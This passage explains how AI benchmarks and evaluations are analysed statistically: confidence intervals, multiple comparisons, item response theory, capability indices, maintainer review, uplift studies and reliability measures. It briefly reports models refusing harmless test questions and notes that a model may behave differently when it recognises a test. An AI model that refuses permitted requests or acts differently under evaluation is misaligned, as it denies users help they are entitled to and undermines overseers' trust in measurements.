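Clustered questions and paired comparisons are harder to handle on small tests. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, Miller's clustered formula also gave intervals that missed the true value too often. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for clusters was accurate at every size they tried, up to 100 questions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items, but finds that Bowyer and colleagues' method for paired comparisons gets worse above about 125. That method draws 10,000 guesses at the true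 accuracies and gives more weight to those that fit the results. As the data grow, probably too few of the guesses fit well, so the method would be a poor choice for the 198 questions here. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give a number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe, because that number depends on the test. The alternatives for a single score are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large tests, so evaluators have little reason to risk using the approximation.

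### Many comparisons

Suppose the developer of model B compares it with an equally good rival on 20 unrelated benchmarks, testing each difference at the 5% level. The chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of at least one in B's favour is 40%. If the developer advertises only a benchmark where B came out ahead, readers can't tell from the advertisement that the result was luck.

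Comparing many models on one benchmark has the same effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions. Four models make six pairs, and at least one pair appeared significantly different in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would give 26%, but the rate is lower here because the pairs share models. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false alarm rate to 4.2%.

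Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three fell just short of significance under a different but equally defensible method, so rankings this close can depend on which method the analyst chooses.

Correcting for many comparisons reduces power. If A and B were two of six models and the evaluator compared all 15 pairs, she would need about 1,320 questions instead of 725 to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap. Even very large tests may not distinguish models with adjacent ranks. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, ranked nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models weren't significant. The paper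 used published averages, though, and more of the gaps might have been significant with question-by-question results.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help if the standard errors ignore clustering among the questions. *Tacet* (2026) applied a Bonferroni correction to 8,911 comparisons but treated each SWE-bench task as independent, although many come from the same software project. After the correction, 6,467 comparisons were still significant. An evaluator therefore needs standard errors that account for clustering before correcting for the number of comparisons.

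Choosing a winner also inflates the winner's score, just as reporting the best of 20 equally good prompts does. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% on tests like the 198-question test, and their results correlate at 0.5. The highest score will be about 83% on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens even when no questions have leaked, so keeping them private doesn't prevent it.

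In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, found the model that scored highest on it, and measured how much better that model did on the subset than on all the tasks. They then scaled the difference down, because luck has less effect on a larger test. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two of 173 entries had tied at 79.2%, which they estimate was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

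To test the method, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They also put models in the same tier when the data couldn't determine their order, and 13 entries shared the top tier on SWE-bench Verified. The proof behind the method assumes that models in a tier are exactly equal, which is rarely true, so the test on real data is the better reason to trust the method.

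### Mixed models

A mixed model is a statistical model that estimates the effects of AI systems and questions together, where the methods above handle questions, repeated answers and comparisons one at a time. In its simplest form, the odds that a system answers a question correctly depend on the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The word "mixed" refers to the treatment of the two parts. The systems are fixed, because the evaluator wants to know about those particular ones, while the questions are random, because they stand for a larger population. (The item response models in "Estimating underlying abilities from many tests" are close relatives.)

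Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave intervals that were much too wide because it includes variation between questions, which doesn't matter when the questions are fixed.

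The fitted models also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 systems, and that the question writers' difficulty labels did little to predict which questions were hard for the systems. On BIG-Bench Hard, the systems averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table task were more consistent than on the logic task when a question was repeated, but varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore add questions to the table task, but would gain more from repeated answers on the logic task.

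The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. A typical mixed model assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that ability and difficulty add together on a log-odds scale. It would fit badly if, for instance, some questions were easy for one company's systems and hard for everyone else's. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, which may also reveal faulty questions.

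Leaving a variable out of a statistical model can be as harmful as making a wrong assumption. Mandujano Reyes at first included the subject of each MMLU-Pro question but not the question itself. The standard error of the gap between two systems was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding the individual questions reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired analysis. For two systems and one set of independent questions, a properly specified model gives the same answer as Miller's paired formula, so the added complexity has no benefit. The model becomes useful with many systems, uneven groups of questions or several levels of clustering.

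*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, introduces a Bayesian version for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results each. It uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, and moves it further when the group has less data. For example, an agent that passes two out of two coding tasks but only half of the similar tasks won't get an estimate near 100% for coding. This makes estimates from small groups less erratic, but it can hide a real exception, such as a dangerous skill that the agent has in only one area.

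An example from Luettgau and colleagues shows that evaluators still have to choose the estimand first, because no statistical method can choose it for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES estimates overall performance at about midway between the coding and reasoning scores. Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates performance, but it is the right answer for a user whose questions come in those proportions. The midpoint suits a user who values coding and reasoning equally.

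They also propose treating two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky because a system tested on only a few tasks will have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. To show that two systems are equivalent, an evaluator should decide how large a difference would matter, then check that the interval for the difference between the two scores excludes differences that large.

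### Uncertainty from prompts and judges

All the intervals so far assume that the prompt and the scoring stay the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that ignoring the variation from these choices becomes more misleading as a test grows. Suppose that equally good wordings of the prompt change model A's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 198 questions and one wording, the true standard error is √(2.8² + 2²), or about 3.5 points instead of 2.8. With 20,000 questions, the usual formula gives 0.3 points, but the true standard error is still 2.0. Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from the wording, which shrinks only if the score is averaged over several wordings.

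The choices that add most to a score's uncertainty vary from test to test. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three LLM judges rated 141 responses. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions. In the safety test and a second application, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Three judges are too few to measure precisely how much judges differ, but an evaluator can use a small trial like this to decide whether to add questions or judges.

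Judges can also be wrong in the same direction, which averaging won't fix. Arawjo found that researchers who run significance tests directly on judges' scores get too many false positives. For several common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when judges and people agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because a consistent judge with a slight bias gives a precise but wrong estimate of the difference being tested. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of human ratings, like the earlier correction for a grader's mistakes, and includes the correction's uncertainty in the interval.

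### What no interval covers

Sampling error is only one reason a score can be wrong. If 40 of the 198 questions were in model B's training data, and B would otherwise have missed eight of them, that alone would explain its eight-question lead. Running both models ten times would make the lead look more certain, because B would get those eight questions right in every run.

Wrong answer keys could also account for the lead, since an error rate of 5% would affect about ten questions.

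A narrow interval also doesn't show that the test measures the right construct. Suppose a company wants contract summaries and tests A and B on 7,250 science questions instead of 725. It would get a more precise comparison of their science ability, but it still wouldn't know which one summarizes contracts better.

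## Estimating underlying abilities from many tests

Even if nobody has tested models A and B on contracts, the company may have their scores on dozens of other tests. Those scores can help it choose between the models, provided that summarising contracts draws on abilities the other tests measure. To investigate this, researchers build a table with a row for each model and a column for each item or benchmark, and estimate the models' abilities from it. They can also look for convergent and discriminant evidence that a benchmark measures what its makers claim.

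### A curve for every item

A score of 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating test-takers' ability and the items' difficulty together. Livingston explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* that examiners can then report fair scores even when each person receives a different random set of items.

In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

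P = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- θ is the **ability** of the model taking the test.
- *b* is the item's **difficulty**, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
- *a* is the item's **discrimination**, or how steeply that chance rises around the 50% point.

If a model has an ability of 1 and an item has a difficulty of 0, the model's chance of success is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. For a weaker model with an ability of −1, the chances are 27% and 12%, so the item with the higher *a* separates the two models better. The simplest mixed models for a single benchmark give every item the same *a*. Multiple-choice items often need a third parameter to account for guessing. With four options, the chance of success for very weak models approaches 25% instead of 0, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

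Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable. An item's discrimination, *a*, comes out negative when weak models pass the item more often than strong ones, which can be a sign that its answer key is wrong. If one developer's models succeed on an item far more often than other models of the same estimated ability, the item may have leaked to that developer.

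### Choosing the next question

An item's information, *a*²P(1 − P), measures how much one answer helps to estimate a model's ability. It shrinks quickly when the item is too easy for the model.

| Ability minus difficulty | Information if *a* = 1 | Information if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0013 |

The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With *a* at 1, a hundred well-matched items give a standard error of 0.2. If the items were all four units too easy, the evaluator would need about 1,400 of them for the same precision. A highly discriminating item gives more information than a less discriminating one near its own difficulty, but less far away from it. Benchmark makers therefore have to trade precision against range. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with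 1,000 questions. The test is precise over a narrow range of ability if the questions are all about equally hard, but if their difficulty varies widely, it covers a wide range with few questions at each level.

Adaptive testing avoids much of this trade-off. The software starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates the test-taker's ability from the answer, picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability, and repeats until the standard error is small enough. MOCCA (2024), a reading test for American schoolchildren, replaced its fixed 40-item forms with an adaptive version to get more precise results from fewer items. The savings could be large when testing an AI agent if each task costs several dollars to run.

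The method needs reliable item parameters from models that took the test earlier. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the item estimates and the rankings unstable. Adaptive testing also relies on success at hard items predicting success at easy ones, which holds better for people than for language models. Once a model had answered a few hard items correctly, the software would stop giving it easy ones, so the evaluator would never see the easy items it fails.

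### Why benchmarks move together

Item response models usually assume a single ability. Factor analysis is used to estimate how many abilities are needed to explain a table of scores. It models each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, with weights called loadings, plus an error specific to that test. If two mathematics tests load heavily on one factor and a history test doesn't, there is some evidence that the mathematics tests have convergent and discriminant validity.

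Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues tested 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, along with three factors that they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac tested 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in scores. They named this factor "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence research.

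The correlations may have explanations other than the ability the factor is named after. The factor may track model size and training compute, since larger models trained for longer do better at almost everything. The tests may also share a format, so that skill at multiple choice, for instance, raises all the scores.

If format is responsible, the correlations should weaken when evaluators ask the same questions in different formats, whereas if size is responsible, they should weaken among models of equal size. But size and general ability could both be responsible, because greater size may give a model a general ability that helps it at everything. Removing the effect of size would then also remove part of the effect of that ability.

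### Kearns's structured capabilities model

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns tried to separate size from ability by combining factor analysis with scaling laws, the regular patterns in how language models improve with more size, data and computing power. In the resulting "structured capabilities model", the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) influences several hidden abilities. These abilities, along with errors specific to each test, influence the scores.

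Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, so size explains only some of the correlation.

Kearns then fitted five factors in four ways, with and without model size, and with scores either as plain percentages or converted to a log-odds scale that allows for guessing. The conversion matters because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. The table shows how much of the tasks' shared variance each of the two largest factors accounts for.

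| Scores | Size included? | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | No | 72% | 16% |
| Log-odds | No | 41% | 37% |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant general factor is an illusion. The table doesn't support this, because the factor had already split in two when the scores were converted to log-odds, before size was added. Adding size to the log-odds version hardly changed the shares. It improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but made the others slightly worse.

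In the second experiment, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%. The main comparison was with a method by Ruan and colleagues, which also compresses the scores into a few dimensions but does not allow for errors specific to one test. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for that of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

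Kearns's model beat the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64, against the usual threshold of 0.05). A task-by-task comparison, which suits these data better, gives a *p* of about 0.18. One task, on working out when someone could have gone somewhere, accounts for about 70% of the total advantage. The experiment is good evidence that scores on other tests predict better than size alone, but weak evidence that Kearns's way of using those scores is the best.

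It does little to test the other interpretations. Parameter count is a poor proxy for training compute, because developers can train two models of the same size for very different lengths of time. All 19 tasks were also multiple choice, so the shared format could explain some of the remaining correlation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, assumes a single general ability for simplicity and uses it to compare models that never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the original method, which applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of individual items. A model's expected score therefore depends on its capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

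The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, which is enough if the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. For example, an old model that would score 0% on today's hardest mathematics test can be compared with a new model that would get nearly everything right on an easy test, because the models and benchmarks in between link them.

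The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the gap between them. One point changes a score more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4.

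| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

One point on the index adds about 2 percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI near the middle of the curve, but almost nothing near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI also gives a rougher comparison, that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete in METR's tests.

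Small differences on the index mean little. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, but each score's 90% interval spans about six points.

The model of Ho and colleagues, which summarizes ability in one number, explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Its errors had a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with 160 points for mathematics and 155 overall, which does better on mathematics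 than its overall score would suggest.

People fit a single scale even less well. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating suits both. It therefore gives each test-taker four abilities.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding any data. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit the curves to individual questions, but for many benchmarks only average scores are available.

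### Rating what each item requires

Factor analysis and the ECI both infer abilities from differences between models. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers from Cambridge, Microsoft, Princeton and elsewhere, objects that the results therefore depend on which models are included. If every model of a generation can follow a simple instruction, that ability causes no differences in score, so factor analysis won't find it. It will also miss an ability that none of them has. The team thinks this helps explain why different studies have found one, two or three factors.

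In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues start from the items instead. They define 18 scales in advance, for demands such as reasoning, attention, and knowledge of particular sciences, and write a rubric for each. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate each item on every scale. A question about a ninety-page equipment contract might rate high on comprehension and low on mathematics, regardless of which models can answer it. The ratings cover 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

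The researchers then run a model on the items and measure how its success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives a profile of 18 ability levels, which they compare with the demands of a new item to predict whether the model will get it right. They measure the predictions by how often an item the model got right has a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, where guessing would achieve 50%. For 15 models, the figure was 78–88% on new items from familiar tasks and 73–85% on unfamiliar tasks. This is more useful to the contract company than an overall score, since contracts would be an unfamiliar task.

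Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark measures. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the demands that the makers claimed to test with those that the items actually tested. SciBench matched best, where 40% of all the demands claimed or tested were both. Nine benchmarks, including versions of the SAT and the LSAT, had no overlap. This may partly come from how the team translated the makers' descriptions into its own 18 categories, so a 0% match is a reason to look at the items but doesn't prove that the test is useless.

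Even with rubrics, the estimates depend partly on people's choices. Someone has to pick the scales, and a different language model might rate the items differently, although human raters have checked the annotations. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* warns that no current item is rated above level 5, which weakens the estimates for the most capable models. It also warns that the tests include no agent tasks and that its data include no Claude models.

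That study found nearly linear progress and no sign of a change of pace. Epoch AI, however, found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. The missing models and missing hard items may explain the disagreement, and so may the scales themselves. *General capability*, a forum post, argues that the size of a step on the ECI depends on modelling assumptions. Stretching the upper part of the scale and changing the shape of the curves to match would leave the predicted scores exactly the same, but progress would appear to accelerate more.

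### Why a good fit doesn't establish validity

If every pair of tests in a table correlates at 0.64, a single factor with a loading of 0.8 on each test fits perfectly, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. The calculation is the same whether the factor is general ability, model size or skill at multiple choice. With several factors, an analyst can also mix them into new ones and adjust the loadings without changing the fit.

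There may also be no common factor. Truong and Koyejo describe network models, in which abilities affect one another directly. For example, better reading might improve a model's mathematics, which might improve its coding. Such a network can produce almost the same correlations as a single underlying ability. Because of this identifiability problem, researchers can't show that a test meets Borsboom's causal condition from scores alone, however many they collect.

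The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers build predictive models on top of them. If quite different sets of scales work about equally well, their predictive success can't show which of them corresponds to real abilities.

Experiments can separate some of the explanations. Besides varying the question format, researchers could train models of equal size on different data and see which scores change together. Kearns suggests going further and altering the internal circuits that researchers have linked to an ability. If only the scores that should depend on that ability fell, the result would be much stronger evidence than any correlation.

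Related models in the table aren't independent samples, so treating them as independent makes a result seem more certain than it is. Kearns's 4,395 models come from a leaderboard with only 64 distinct architectures, and many are probably variants of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac cut a similar list from 3,862 models to 591 to remove such near-duplicates. AI companies also release mainly the models that did well in their own tests and replace them within months, so the population of models changes much faster than a human population.

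Scales can also drift as tests and models change. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2, released in July 2025, an ECI of 134.9 in an early version of the index. By September 2026 its score was 140.6, although the two reference models were still at 130 and 150. The difference equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI added benchmarks and models and changed its fitting method between the two versions, and the scores may come from different runs of Kimi K2. Anyone studying a trend should take all the scores from one version of the index.

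Linking an old test to its successor depends on similar choices. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, a gain on the old test corresponded to an almost equal gain on the new one (a slope of 0.98), as if the new test were harder by a fixed amount. The slope was 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. Six models are too few to establish which scale is right. Costa recommends choosing models for such comparisons that cover the whole range of scores and several model families.

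## From a test score to performance in real use

Even if model B still beats model A after the contract company's evaluator has checked the answer key, the harness and the statistics, her managers don't yet know how well B will do in the purchasing department. Real contracts may be messier than the test items, and B's results will depend partly on the people using it. A model with a good average score can still be erratic, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

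### Tidy tests and messy work

SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. A software project's maintainers want more than that before they merge a change into the official code. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 repairs by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the 265 repairs that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for maintainers' inconsistency.

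To measure that inconsistency, METR also submitted 47 human repairs that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. If the maintainers recognised some of the old human repairs, the 68% is too high and the 24-point gap is exaggerated.

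Some rejected repairs were only badly written, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what models can do. None of the models was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different today. Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

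*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge the model's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers, which covers matters such as style and the project's conventions. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 with the same aim. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

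That is far below recent scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the standard is stricter and partly because the problems are harder. A rubric costs less than having a maintainer read every change and gives more consistent results. But METR's maintainers rejected a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so a rubric may reflect one maintainer's taste.

An employer can also test models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its own capabilities index. Other employers may have easier work or lower standards, but the result shows why a buyer shouldn't assume that a highly ranked model is ready to replace staff.

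### What happens when people use the model

An uplift study randomly assigns people or individual tasks to work with or without an AI system, then compares the speed or quality of the work. The result reflects the whole interaction between user and model, including time spent writing prompts, checking answers and repairing mistakes.

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up experienced open-source developers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR notes that the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so the slowdown would have been hard to predict from the benchmark scores.

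This result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. In February 2026, METR published estimates from a follow-up trial with newer tools. Developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the trial probably underestimated the benefit, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI may help most with those tasks.

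METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measures how much the newer model added on one task, but it can't measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

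Uplift studies take a lot of staff time because people's working times vary so much. Suppose the contract company wants to detect a 20% saving in time, and tasks commonly take half or twice as long as usual (a standard deviation of 0.7 in the natural logarithm of the time). A standard power calculation gives about 155 tasks in each group. If a task takes two hours, the study needs around 600 hours of staff time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the study ends.

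In an open-world evaluation, an AI system works on a long task in a real setting while people closely observe what it does. In Project Vend (2025), for example, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model lost money, partly because customers talked it into giving them discounts. Benchmark designers who hadn't thought of haggling customers would not have tested for this weakness.

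The contract company could do the same by letting an agent handle one department's renewals for a month. It would have to pay somebody to watch the agent and stop it from sending a disastrous notice. That person would also have to record each intervention, because an agent that succeeds after ten interventions hasn't done the job alone. The trial would also produce only a single result. Nobody could repeat it exactly, and another agent would face different suppliers. Open-world evaluations are therefore good for discovering what can go wrong, but poor for ranking models or estimating how often a failure occurs.

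### Success once and success every time

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on each try at a task. In four independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries. Pass@k is useful for a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^k is useful for a manager who relies on every contract summary without checking it.

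Real tries are rarely independent in this sense, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are impossible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%. Independent tries at 50% would give a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%, but this pattern gives about 65% and 35%. An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass@4 or pass^4 from the average and has to run each task several times.

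*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured models' consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, changing details such as names or the layout of an image. Every model answered each of the 544 prompts six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right all 16 times if it answered each of a question's four versions four times.

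| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Opus 5.5 scores less than 7 points below Astra on a single try, but 29 points below when a model must answer correctly on all 16 tries. Refusals of harmless questions account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall. Across all 18 models, about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and more reasoning hardly helped with those. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its 16-try score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

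Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because they get nearly every question right at least once in 16 tries. This is a weak test of ability, since a model would pass it by solving one version of a question even if it never solved the other three. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like a missing ability than inconsistency. Most of Astra's remaining failures are of this kind. Its chance of getting the same prompt right four times in a row is 97.5%, almost the same as on a single try, so asking it again would rarely help.

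The scores also don't estimate reliability on everyday questions, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of the models they used for development had failed it. Most of the models in the final test came out later, but the prompts still concentrate on known weak spots.

Getting the right result repeatedly is only part of an agent's reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures for them.

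| Property | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with rephrased requests and faulty tools? | Accuracy with the change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | One minus the average squared gap between its confidence and the result (1 or 0) |
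| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | One minus the rate of rule violations times their average severity |

An agent that succeeds half the time on every task gets 0 for consistency, and one that always succeeds or always fails gets 1. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly states that most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

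Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Their measures aren't entirely independent of accuracy, although they describe them that way. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task can't score below 0.81 for consistency, so very accurate agents will look consistent by this measure. The slow progress applies to models from before early 2026, whose accuracy was still low enough to allow much lower consistency scores.

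### What makes a human baseline sound

A human baseline is the result that people get on the same test as the model. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are known to be "easy for people" because people tried them, but only about a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had a human baseline. A useful baseline matches the claim the evaluator wants to make. To claim that a model can replace contract lawyers, an evaluator needs to test contract lawyers, not students. The lawyers need the same contracts and instructions as the model, a reason to try hard, and marking by the same rules. Marking matters because people's work can fail too. When maintainers reviewed repairs for METR, they passed 68% of the human ones. An evaluator who assumed that every human repair would pass would have compared the models with 100% instead.

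Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question, and excluded anyone who had written or reviewed it. These people had only pen and paper or a plain notepad, because the models had no tools. This is a fair way to compare unaided people with unaided models, but a company's staff would have calculators and web search.

People got 80.3% of the first 315 questions right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four people who tried it had solved, along with others that had faults, and the score rose to 90.8%. Some of this rise is probably luck, since a question could have been kept because those four people happened to do well on it. A new group might score lower on the same questions.

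Even 90.8% is lower than the single-try scores of most leading models. Nobody tested whether people can get 16 out of 16. If a person had a 90.8% chance on every try and the tries were independent, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and someone who knew that every answer mattered would check more carefully. But without a human baseline for repeated success, the exam can't show that people are more reliable than the best models, only that models fail on some things most people find easy.

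### Time horizons

METR's time horizon relies on human baselines more heavily than most measures, because it rates a model's ability by how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon does not measure the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than the person's.

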